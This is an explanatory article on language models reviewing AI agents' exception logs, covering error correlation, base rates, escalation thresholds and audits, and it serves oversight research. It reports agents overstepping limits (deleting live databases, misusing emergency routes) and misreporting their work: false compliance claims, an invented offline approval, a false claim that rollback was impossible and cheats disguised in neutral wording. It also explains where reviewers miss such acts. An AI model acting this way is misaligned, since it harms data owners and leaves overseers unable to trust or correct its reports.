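# Language models as first reviewers of AI agents' exception logs, and what they miss

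## What exception logs are and how a model reviews them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools such as a command line, a database or an email account. Organisations usually give these agents written rules, some of which contain an exception clause that says when the agent may depart from the rule. An agent that relies on the clause files a declaration, which briefly records the rule, the action, the facts the agent claims and its reason. The declarations form an exception log. When there are too many for people to read, a second language model, the reviewer, reads each entry first and decides which ones a person will see.

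Exception clauses often have limits. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes one from the default rules of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It lets the agent delete local files inside its project, but not irreversibly destroy files that already existed. Anthropic also keeps a separate list of blocks that nothing can lift, whatever the user has asked for. A stricter design, *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), reserves the emergency override for human operators, who must sign each use, and keeps the credentials away from agents. Agents under that design declare no emergencies, so nobody has to review their declarations, but an agent facing a real emergency at night has to wait for an operator to sign the override.

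### A deletion during an outage

Suppose a company forbids its agents to delete data on shared storage, except in a declared emergency, when an agent may delete files that the system can regenerate, and only as many as it takes to restore service. One night the ordering system stops because the shared disk is full. An agent responsible for keeping the system running deletes a directory, the system restarts, and the agent files this entry:

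- Rule: no deletion of shared data; emergency exception used.
- Action: deleted the directory "exports-old" at 02:14.
- Facts: ordering system down since 02:05; shared disk full; directory held only temporary files.
- Reason: freeing space was the fastest way to restore service, and no engineer answered.

The last line is the justification text, which gives the agent's argument for the deletion. Agents also write such text elsewhere, such as in messages and final reports.

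To judge the entry, a reviewer has to determine whether the claimed facts were true, whether the clause covers such facts, and whether the deletion stayed within what the clause allows.

The declaration can't prove that the facts it states were true. Monitoring records would show when the ordering system stopped and how full the disk was. The directory's contents are harder to check because the agent has deleted them, so the reviewer would need a backup or an old file listing. A false entry can also be an honest mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions, such as an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test one. An agent that made the same mistake about "exports-old" would file a properly completed but false declaration.

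The reviewer can decide whether the clause covers the case mostly by reading the entry and the rule. It can assume every claimed fact is true and check whether a full disk counts as a declared emergency under the rule. If the company requires a named manager to declare an emergency and the entry mentions no manager, the clause does not apply, even if the outage was real.

The closest experiment to this situation comes from Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, who put 12 open models to work in simulated organisations on tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. Many of the tools had an emergency option that required a stated reason. An internal document set the conditions for using it, and the situation never met them. Of 178 violations that a model judge examined, 63 went through such an option, and in 30% of the 178 the agent gave as one of its reasons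 that the exception applied. In one run the agent had to pay out a research grant that still lacked a second signature. It wrote down that the emergency route was for re-sending payments the bank had returned, used the route anyway, and reported that it had paid "as per the documentation". A reviewer with the document to hand, and no better reason than that one, could have rejected the entry on the wording alone. (The 178 cases all come from tasks where the model broke the rule when told to keep going until the work was done, and kept it otherwise. They show how such violations happen but not how common they are.)

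Reading a clause correctly is still difficult for a model. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its reviewer had let through, it found that in most cases the reviewer had detected the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to consent for that particular action. That judgment is similar to deciding whether a clause covers a case.

A reviewer needs both the entry and other evidence to judge whether the deletion stayed within the clause. If clearing 20 gigabytes would have restarted the ordering system and the agent removed 400, it went too far, but the entry shows this only if the agent included the figures. The reviewer would also need the record of commands to confirm that the agent deleted nothing else.

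A reviewer that has only the declaration and the rule can reject an entry when the claimed facts, even if true, would not satisfy the clause. It cannot confirm an entry, because it has only the agent's word for the facts.

### From declaration to decision

The declaration goes to the reviewer along with the text of the rule and whatever records the system supplies. The reviewer either clears the entry, which then passes without human attention, or escalates it to a person, who decides whether the exception was justified and what to do next. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends a similar process to its customers. An automated filter comes first, then a person receives a request containing the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history, and finally the process records who decided and why. The nearest working systems are the approval reviewers for coding agents,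 some of which have a further option. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which serves the company's coding agent Codex, can deny a request and send the agent back to find a safer way or ask the user.

People see only what the reviewer escalates, unless someone samples the rest. If the reviewer wrongly clears the deletion of "exports-old", people discover the error when another team looks for its files.

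Organisations accept this mainly because of volume. At five minutes each, a thousand declarations would take one person about 83 hours, and five minutes is not long enough to check the facts behind a deletion. The records needed to check them can be enormous. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs demonstrated *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing agents' transcripts, on an evaluation that had generated almost 13 million tokens (words or parts of words). *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) argues that as agents do more, checking their work becomes the bottleneck, and that even with detailed records, a person still has to work out which steps support which claim. Lee and colleagues faced this problem in their own research and had a model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read their sample of 358 transcripts.

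Constant requests also take up people's time and attention. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from inside OpenAI: of 10,000 agent actions, 720 would have stopped to wait for a person under manual approval, compared with 3 when a model reviewed them. People may not read such requests closely, either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This may be because most of the requests are harmless, but a person who has approved the last thirty is unlikely to study the next one carefully. A model at least applies the same procedure to every entry.

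### Before the action or after it

A reviewer that sees the request at 02:13 can prevent the deletion, but it has to decide using only what is known at that moment, while the ordering system is down and every minute of delay costs money. A reviewer that reads the entry the next morning can consult the incident report, the full record of commands and perhaps a complaint from the team that owned the files. It can recommend tightening the clause, withdrawing the agent's access or restoring a backup, but if there was no backup, the files can't be recovered.

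Agents can do damage before any later check can stop it. Euronews (2026) reported that an agent took nine seconds to delete a database behind PocketOS, a booking system for rental businesses. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken only when someone asked for an explanation. Later review can still be fairly quick. IT Brief UK describes a system at OpenAI in which a model reads internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they end, assigns each a category and a severity, and sends suspicious ones to people.

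Emergency clauses have traditionally relied on later review because they exist to spare someone the wait for permission. That reason is weaker when a model can answer within seconds. The company could require its agent to get clearance even at 02:13, as long as it accepts that the reviewer will have little evidence and will sometimes delay a deletion that the ordering system badly needed.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

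If "exports-old" held another team's only copy of its sales records, the exception was unjustified, and the reviewer's decision to clear it was a miss. Suppose instead that the directory did hold temporary files, that the emergency was properly declared, and that the agent deleted no more than it had to. In that case, a reviewer that escalated or blocked the deletion raised a false alarm. Anthropic uses the common technical names, "false negative" for a miss and "false positive" for a false alarm. Some studies count approvals as the positive result, which reverses the two terms.

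The base rate is the share of all entries that are in fact unjustified. Say the company's agents file 1,000 declarations in a year and 20 of them are unjustified, a base rate of 2%. A reviewer that clears 3 of those 20 has a miss rate of 15%. If it also escalates 49 of the 980 justified entries, its false-alarm rate is 5%, and people receive 66 entries, of which 17 are unjustified. The company would see only those 66 entries, so it could not compute the miss rate or the base rate until someone checked a sample of the entries the reviewer cleared.

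### Undeclared exceptions and uncheckable facts

All these figures cover only the exceptions that agents declare. If an agent deletes the directory without filing an exception, the deletion counts as neither a miss nor a false alarm, and the log shows no sign of it. OpenAI acknowledges an equivalent limit in Auto-review, which evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary.

How often agents would keep quiet about a real exception is uncertain, because the available figures measure different things. After the 178 violations that Lee and colleagues had judged, 67 of the agents' final reports disclosed the violation, 60 falsely claimed compliance, and nearly all the others described the action without calling it a violation. (A model sorted the reports, and two passes over 21 of the runs agreed on the category 86% of the time, which measures consistency, not accuracy.) In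 *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents were silent much less often. Their stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of the 6,743 trials where they recommended a supplier against a certification rule. But a declaration is more like a final report than like reasoning, and an agent can reason about a rule at length and then not mention it to the user.

Models also differ a great deal in whether they cheat and how clearly they report it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) set agents coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes and told the user about the contradiction in 238 of them. Many of the agents that did cheat only partially disclosed it, using neutral language such as "compatibility value" for a special case they had written. An exception log entry written this way would not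 look like an exception.

Finding undeclared exceptions requires a record that the agent does not write. Lee and colleagues detected violations with code that read the tools' audit logs and the state of the server, and ignored the agents' own reports. The company in the example could compare every deletion on shared storage with the exception log and investigate those without an entry. This would be worthwhile, but it is a separate check from reviewing the exceptions that agents declare.

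False facts are a separate problem, and a reviewer cannot catch them when no record bears on the claim. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, a regulatory return was still waiting for the finance chief's signature. The agent added a note that he had approved it "offline via email" and submitted the return, and the tool accepted both. A reviewer cannot use the tool's log to disprove an approval that supposedly happened outside the tool. Other models do this too. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found that customer-service agents said something untrue that made the action look permitted before 26% of 227 policy-breaking changes, and before none of 667 permitted ones.

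Sometimes the only way to expose a false claim is to act as if it were false. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that the agent then told the user a rollback was impossible, but the user tried one anyway and got his data back. A reviewer reading the agent's account would have had no reason to doubt the claim about the rollback.

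Making declarations compulsory does more to prevent missing declarations than false ones. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) examined open-source projects that require contributors to disclose AI use. Some agents named the wrong company as their maker, and some ticked a box stating that no AI was involved. Feedback could get an agent to add a missing disclosure, but it did not correct dishonest ones.

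### Where the evidence comes from

No published study appears to have tested a language model on a formal exception log, so the evidence has to come from similar systems. Approval reviewers for coding agents are the closest match, because they apply written rules with exceptions to real actions and their makers have published error rates. But they mostly judge proposed actions, whereas the entry about "exports-old" reports a deletion already done.

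Models that judge finished runs are closer to that situation. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), models checked whether completed agent runs, including 300 from airline and retail customer service, complied with policy. They saw a record of the run itself, which is more than a reviewer gets from an agent's four-line account, so the results may overstate how well a model would review declarations.

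Evidence on the human side of the process comes from studies of people who work alongside automated triage and from hospital records. Many hospitals let staff open a patient's file in an emergency without the usual permission, provided they give a reason that someone can check later. The records of these reasons are effectively exception logs written by people.

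## Theory: shared misses, base rates and escalation thresholds

Suppose the company whose agent deleted "exports-old" tests its reviewer on a few hundred invented situations in which the emergency exception does not apply, and the reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of them. The reviewer will probably clear more than 10% of the unjustified entries in the real log, because those cases are harder. An agent that correctly judges that the exception does not apply has no reason to file a declaration. Unless the agent is lying, an unjustified entry reaches the log only because the agent wrongly judged it to be justified, and a reviewer that misjudges similar situations will tend to accept it.

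### How often the reviewer repeats the agent's mistake

Take all the situations in which the exception does not apply. Let a be the share in which the agent wrongly thinks it does, and r the share in which the reviewer would wrongly think so if it saw them all. If the two models erred independently, both would be wrong in a share a·r of the situations. Correlated errors make the overlap larger. The correlation coefficient ρ measures by how much: it is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. By its definition,

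P(both err) = a·r + ρ·√(a(1−a)·r(1−r))

Dividing by a gives the share of the agent's mistakes that the reviewer repeats:

P(reviewer errs | agent errs) = r + ρ·√(r(1−r)(1−a)/a)

With a = r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the square root is 0.9 and the miss rate is 0.1 + 0.27, or 37%. It would be 10% if the errors were independent. Because the log contains only situations the agent got wrong, the company would have the 37% miss rate, almost four times the rate its test suggested.

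A more intuitive calculation gives the same number. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a specification for simulating organisations of people and agents, assumes that with probability ρ a single random draw decides whether all the agents err, and that otherwise each agent errs independently. Once the agent has erred, the reviewer is certain to err in 30% of cases and errs at its usual 10% rate in the other 70%, which gives 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37. This shortcut works only if both models have the same error rate. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) makes the same assumption and gives a reason to expect a ρ well above zero, which is that agents running on the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors.

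A better agent does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. Suppose the agent improves until it errs in only 2% of the situations, while the reviewer stays at 10% and ρ at 0.3. The reviewer would then repeat 73% of the agent's mistakes. The company is still better off because far fewer mistakes get through, but the reviewer contributes less. ρ might well change as the agent improves. It also can't reach 1 when the two error rates differ. Its maximum here is about 0.43, because the shared mistakes can't outnumber the agent's mistakes. For both reasons, a ρ measured on one pair of models is not a safe input to the formula for another pair with different error rates.

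*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap in errors between two conventional classifiers, not language models, that sorted 82,332 records of network traffic by severity. One was wrong on 19.3% of the records and the other on 19.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The second classifier therefore erred on 69% of the records that the first got wrong, which matches what the formula gives for their measured correlation of 0.61. The system treats disagreement between the classifiers as a sign that a case needs attention, but 57% of its errors occurred where the two agreed.

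An exception log has the same weakness. Every entry starts from the agent's judgement that the exception was justified, and the reviewer escalates only when it disagrees. If both wrongly judge an exception to be justified, it is not escalated. McDonnell and colleagues also found that making one classifier slightly more accurate raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.61 and reduced the number of disagreements. Those shifts are small, and the two classifiers used the same features and training data, so the size of the overlap may not carry over to a pair of language models, though the mechanism should.

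Counting how often two models agree is a misleading way to measure ρ, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of cases because both are usually right. In the company's example, independent models would agree on 82% of the situations and the correlated ones on 87%, but this five-point difference corresponds to a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 37%. Error consistency, a measure that Goel and colleagues build on, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance (5.4 points) by the maximum possible (18 points), which gives 0.3.

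The company also needs to know the correlation for unjustified exceptions specifically. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that models' errors can overlap to a different degree on bad cases than on good ones. They report correlations between the hidden scores they assume lie behind each model's yes or no, so their figures must be converted before they can be used in the formula. A hidden correlation of 0.6, about the average they found between open models from different families, converts to a ρ of about 0.32 when both models err 10% of the time. The example above is therefore plausible, and the next section covers direct measurements.

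The company could only partly fix this by adding reviewers. In Li and Hai's model, the majority vote of an unlimited number of 90%-accurate models with a hidden correlation of 0.6 would still be wrong about 5% of the time. Without the correlation, the error rate would fall to zero. They also note that when errors overlap more on bad cases than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it looks, because a shared mistake can also produce unanimity.

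### How the base rate changes what an escalation means

A miss rate covers only the unjustified entries, and most entries are presumably justified. For example, a reviewer checking a log of 10,000 entries might have a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the rates Anthropic reports for its Claude Code reviewer (discussed in a later section).

| | 1% of entries unjustified | 0.1% of entries unjustified |
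|---|---|---|
| Unjustified entries | 100 | 10 |
| Caught | 83 | about 8 |
| Missed | 17 | about 2 |
| False alarms | about 40 | about 40 |
| Share of escalations that are real | 68% | 17% |

At a base rate of 1%, two thirds of the entries that people receive are real violations. At 0.1%, only about one in six is, although the reviewer has not changed at all. The number of false alarms stays at 40 because the log contains nearly 10,000 justified entries either way. In general, if π is the base rate, d the share of unjustified entries that the reviewer escalates and f its false-alarm rate,

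share of escalations that are real = π·d / (π·d + (1−π)·f)

Published tests of detectors often use far more violations than a real log would contain. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors of compromised or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They then calculated how some detectors would perform at lower rates. One detector scored a hijacked session higher than an ordinary one 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. A language model that checked each of the agent's actions against the user's request ranked sessions better, but at the same 2% rate, only about one in ten of its alerts would be real.

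The formula holds f constant when the base rate changes, but f may change too. Abbasi and colleagues varied only how many of the harmless sessions looked suspicious, and the share of the first detector's alerts that were real ranged from 4% to 12%. Declarations filed during a chaotic outage probably look more suspicious than routine ones, so a company's false alarms could rise in a bad month even if violations don't.

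Some researchers now report results at a stated base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict an agent's misconduct before it happens, assumes a base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its warnings are right. That is a reasonable standard at 8%. But if only 1% of cases were bad, a monitor that barely met the standard would be right in about 21% of its warnings. A company that doesn't know its own base rate therefore can't tell from such a result what share of its warnings would be right.

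Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If a detector recognised all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson believed, without experimental evidence, that a security officer facing the second rate would learn to ignore alarms, even with enough time to investigate them all. This matters for the calculation in the next part, which depends as much on the human reader's attention as on the reviewer's accuracy.

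The cleared entries look reassuring almost regardless of how good the reviewer is. In the log with 1% unjustified entries, the reviewer clears about 9,877, of which 17, or 0.17%, are unjustified, but a reviewer that cleared everything would still be right on roughly 99% of the entries. According to *Argus* (2026), which describes a system where one model reviews another's work, the condition for review to help at all is that the reviewer accepts good work more often than bad work. This is a low bar, since a reviewer that cleared 99% of the justified entries and 90% of the unjustified ones would pass it.

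### Deriving the escalation threshold

So far we have assumed that the reviewer's error rates are fixed. Usually, though, a reviewer can give a probability p that an entry is unjustified, and the company chooses the escalation threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms.

The best threshold comes from comparing the expected cost of the two choices. Let L be the loss from a miss, c the cost of having a person review an entry, and h the chance that the person recognises a violation when looking at one. Clearing the entry costs p·L on average. Escalating it costs c for the person's time, plus p·(1−h)·L for the violations that the person overlooks. Escalating is cheaper when

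c + p·(1−h)·L < p·L

which simplifies to

p > c/(h·L)

Doctors have long used this reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's medical version, in which a doctor finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good, and treats any patient whose probability is higher. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the same principle for classifiers, which is that a classifier should choose the label with the lowest expected cost, even if another label is more likely to be correct.

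If a review costs 10 and a miss costs 5,000, the escalation threshold is 10/5,000, or 0.2%, for a person who catches every violation (h = 1), and 1% for a person who catches one in five (h = 0.2). An entry with a 0.5% chance of being unjustified carries an expected loss of 25. Sending it to the first person costs 10 and prevents all of that loss. Sending it to the second also costs 10 but prevents a loss of only 5, so the company would do better to clear the entry.

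Sending people more entries doesn't make up for careless checking if they will approve those entries anyway. A company would gain more by improving the checking. It also can't choose a sensible escalation threshold until it has measured how often its people catch violations. A later section reports what experiments have found about these catch rates.

At these costs, most escalations should be false alarms. An entry just above a 0.2% threshold is justified about 499 times out of 500 but is still worth reading. The high share of real violations in the 1% log may therefore mean that its reviewer escalates too little. Suppose the 1,000 most suspicious cleared entries contain 10 of the 17 misses. Having people read them would cost 10,000 and prevent losses of 50,000 if they caught every violation. If they caught only one in five, they would prevent losses of 10,000 and the company would just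 break even, because 10 in 1,000 is exactly the 1% threshold at that catch rate.

When review happens after the action, the loss L should include only what the company can still save by finding the violation. If "exports-old" has no backup, a review the next morning can only prevent a repetition, so L is smaller than it was before the deletion and the threshold is higher. The same entry could deserve escalation at 02:13 but not at nine the next morning. The formula also ignores the harm a person does by wrongly rejecting a justified exception. Including that harm would raise the threshold further, particularly in emergencies.

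*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule for models that decide whether to act on their own predictions, assuming the person they escalate to is always right. The model escalates when its confidence that it is correct falls below 1 − c/L. If a mistake costs four times as much as an escalation, the model needs to be at least 75% confident to proceed. At the company's costs, it would need to be at least 99.8% confident.

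All of this depends on p being calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated reviewer gives each of 1,000 entries a 1% chance of being unjustified, about 10 of them are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, under their assumptions, a systematic bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. For example, suppose the reviewer gives a 0.1% chance to each entry in a batch where 1% are unjustified. With attentive people and a threshold of 0.2%, it clears the whole batch. Each entry then carries an expected loss of 50 that a review costing 10 would have prevented.

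A model can estimate its average accuracy well and still misjudge its accuracy in every particular kind of case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from the escalation behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini that it estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but under particular conditions its estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high. A reviewer with errors like these could escalate too many deletions and too few payments, even if its average estimate were accurate.

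Low thresholds make calibration hard to check. If the company investigated 1,000 entries scored at 0.2% and the scores were accurate, it would find about two unjustified entries, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.2% from 0.5% with any confidence.

### When people have too few hours

The threshold formula sends people every entry worth reading, regardless of how many there are. Suppose the company receives 10,000 declarations a month and 800 of them exceed the 0.2% threshold. Reading those 800 at five minutes each would take about 67 hours. If people have only 25 hours, they can read 300.

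When every entry carries the same loss, people should read the 300 with the highest probability of being unjustified. If the 300th has a probability of 1.2%, then 1.2% is the working threshold, six times the one that costs alone would justify. In the formula, the shortage acts as an extra price λ on each review:

p > (c + λ)/(h·L)

The company raises λ until the queue fits the available hours. If the human reviewers are attentive, λ is 50 in this example, so one more review would cost 10 and prevent an expected loss of about 60. This is also a reason to hire another reviewer.

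Losses usually differ between entries, so ranking them by probability alone gives the wrong order. People should start with the entries that have the highest p·h·L per minute of reading, where p is the probability of a problem, h is the chance that a person spots it, and L is the loss. A 0.5% chance of losing 100,000 comes before a 5% chance of losing 2,000, if both take equally long to check and people are equally likely to spot either.

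Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the extra price from the queue itself. In their model, people check AI-written drafts, and every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. As above, the threshold is the cost of a reviewer's time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the cost of an escaped error. As the queue grows, the cost of time rises, and so does the threshold. In their worked example, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% as risky drafts become more common, even though tasks arrive at a constant rate. People also spend less time on the drafts they check.

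Exception logs seem especially exposed to this. A large outage would produce many hurried emergency declarations at once, while the engineers who might check them were busy repairing systems. The company would then check least carefully when its agents were most likely to have gone too far. Bartolucci and Vivo's result is purely theoretical and assumes that people adjust their effort to minimise total cost, but a tired engineer might well behave the same way without calculating anything.

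Tiredness may also lower h as escalations accumulate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 proposed agent actions that a language model had scored for risk. Most of the actions were deliberately hard to judge. The simulated person checked perfectly up to a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When that decline began after 25 reviews, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through.

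The shape of that result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not fit to any real person. Still, if people tire at all, a company can't measure h just once. The threshold determines how many entries people see, the number of entries affects how many violations they catch, and the catch rate in turn affects the threshold. The company would have to set a threshold, measure h at the resulting workload, and repeat until the two are consistent. Even then, the formula would give a threshold slightly too low, because each additional entry also makes people a little worse at reviewing all the rest.

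The company could also respond to an overfull queue without raising the threshold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. The company could, for example, let fewer agents delete shared files until people have caught up. Managers would notice the delayed work, but they generally don't notice the misses caused by a higher threshold.

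### Why misses go uncounted

Suppose people check all 123 escalated entries from the 1% log and make no mistakes. They find 83 violations and 40 false alarms. The other 17 violations, which the reviewer cleared, are logged as justified exceptions, so the company's records show a miss rate of zero.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs when only patients who test positive get the thorough examination that would settle the diagnosis, so nobody finds the patients whom the test missed. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which uses a cheap screening model to decide which pieces of work a more expensive model reads again, has the same gap because errors that the screening model accepts never reach the second review. The company in the example could easily calculate its savings from the share of items escalated, which is 1.2%, but it would have no information about what it had missed.

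Inattentive people also distort the records by marking real violations as false alarms. If they recognise only one violation in five, they will confirm about 17 of the 83 and dismiss the other 66. The company would conclude that 86% of its escalations are false alarms and might raise the threshold to save people's time, even though the reviewer was correct on two thirds of the entries it escalated.

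### Auditing the cleared entries

To learn the reviewer's miss rate, the company has to check some of the entries it cleared. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues for the same practice in systems that read invoices and bank statements. A change in the incoming documents can prompt a closer look, but only regular audits against correct answers can estimate the current error rate. Lonkar's framework also requires a fresh evaluation whenever the model, the prompt or the threshold changes. A reviewer of exception logs would need the same, since any of those changes can alter what it misses.

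A random sample is the simplest audit, and a clean result proves less than one might expect. If a share q of the cleared entries is unjustified, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1−q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300, that is about 5%. So a company that finds no miss in 300 entries can rule out rates above about 1% with the usual 95% confidence, and it can't rule out anything lower. (Statisticians use the shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three.)

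In the 1% log, a 1% rate of violations among the 9,877 cleared entries would mean about 98 misses, more than the 83 violations the reviewer caught. After a clean audit of 300 entries, the reviewer's miss rate could therefore be anything from zero to 54%. The cleared entries actually contain 17 misses, and a sample of 300 would find none of them about 60% of the time. Lowering the 1% limit to 0.2%, the threshold for attentive people, would require a clean sample of 1,500 entries, or roughly 125 hours of review at five minutes each.

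These figures also assume that the auditors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only one in five, a clean sample of 300 rules out only rates above 5%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests measuring the recognition rate by inserting known failures into the stream of requests and counting how many of them people catch. This would also give an estimate of h for the threshold formula.

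The company could plant false entries for the reviewer too, but the reviewer may find violations invented by a tester much easier to spot than those an agent has mistaken for justified exceptions. The agent's own past mistakes would make better test entries, if the company has discovered enough of them.

Auditing by potential harm makes better use of the same hours. Say 500 of the cleared entries involve irreversible deletions or large payments, and the rest are routine. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of the 500. Even if all 15 turned out to be justified, there could still be around 90 serious misses among the other 485. If the company instead audits 200 of the 500 and finds no misses, it can be 95% confident that no more than five remain. That leaves 100 checks for the routine entries, which raises the upper limit on their miss rate from about 1% to about 3%. This is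 acceptable if a routine miss does little harm. To estimate an overall miss rate from such an audit, the company has to weight the two groups by their true sizes, or the serious entries will count for too much.

The reviewer's own scores can also direct the audit towards entries just below the threshold. McDonnell and colleagues' results suggest how much this might achieve. They trained a simple model to rank cases by the risk that the classifiers had underestimated them. Reviewing the top 15% of all cases would have covered 411 of the 448 dangerous mistakes in which both classifiers had called a case normal. But they had correct labels for their network records, while a company starting an exception log has none until people audit entries. Scores also can't reveal shared mistakes made with full confidence, so part of the sample should always be random and include entries that the reviewer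 rated as safe.

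## Experiments on shared mistakes and self-review

In the company's example, the miss rate rose from 10% to 37% because the calculation assumed a correlation of 0.3 between the reviewer's errors and the agent's. Several research teams have measured how much real models' errors overlap. Most used exam questions or comparisons of chatbot answers, so their results show that models share mistakes but not how often two models would misread the same exception clause.

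### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models picked the same option in 60% of such cases. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

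A shared developer raised these rates by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. A shared base architecture, which only the larger leaderboard recorded, added nearly 8 points. Accuracy mattered much more than the developer on the smaller leaderboard, where Kim and colleagues estimate that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. A company that buys its reviewer from a different developer therefore avoids only part of the overlap, possibly the smaller part.

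These percentages can't be used as the correlation ρ in the miss-rate formula. They cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both are wrong. Also, a reviewer of exceptions can only clear or escalate, so two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer, and this measure would be 100% for any pair.

The measure that Goel and colleagues devised, κp, is closer to what the company needs. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Its average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. They then work out how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂,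 and each question has m options,

c_exp = p₁·p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)/(m−1)

κp = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each put 70% on the right option, on average, and every question has ten options. Independent models would agree 50% of the time (49% on the right option and 1% on the same wrong one). If these two agree 65% of the time, κp is 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. Unlike error consistency, which the previous section described, κp doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement. For yes-or-no questions with definite answers, the two measures are equal, and if the models also err equally often, both equal ρ.

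Goel and colleagues calculated κp for 130 models on two sets of hard exam and reasoning questions. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and the more accurate models had more similar errors. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend doesn't come mainly from good models failing on the same few very hard questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind companies use as agents and reviewers. The researchers don't claim to know the cause.

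If the trend holds for exception clauses, a company that upgrades both its agent and its reviewer would see fewer mistakes from each, but the reviewer would catch a smaller share of the agent's remaining mistakes.

### Judges that accept answers like their own

Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity between models affects their judgments of each other's work. Nine models judged 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Across all the pairs, judges gave higher marks to models with errors similar to their own, including models from other developers. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Some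 of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models also resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows why model judges grade too generously. They used one model's own answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge overrated less accurate models because it passed every wrong answer that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it failed correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A reviewer weaker than the agent would also underrate it, escalating justified exceptions that the agent had understood better than the reviewer did.

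In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models check their own answers, answers from their own model family, and answers from other families on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often the answers the checker accepted were right than answers overall. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked those from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems missed more mistakes in their own and their family's answers, but slightly fewer in other families' answers.

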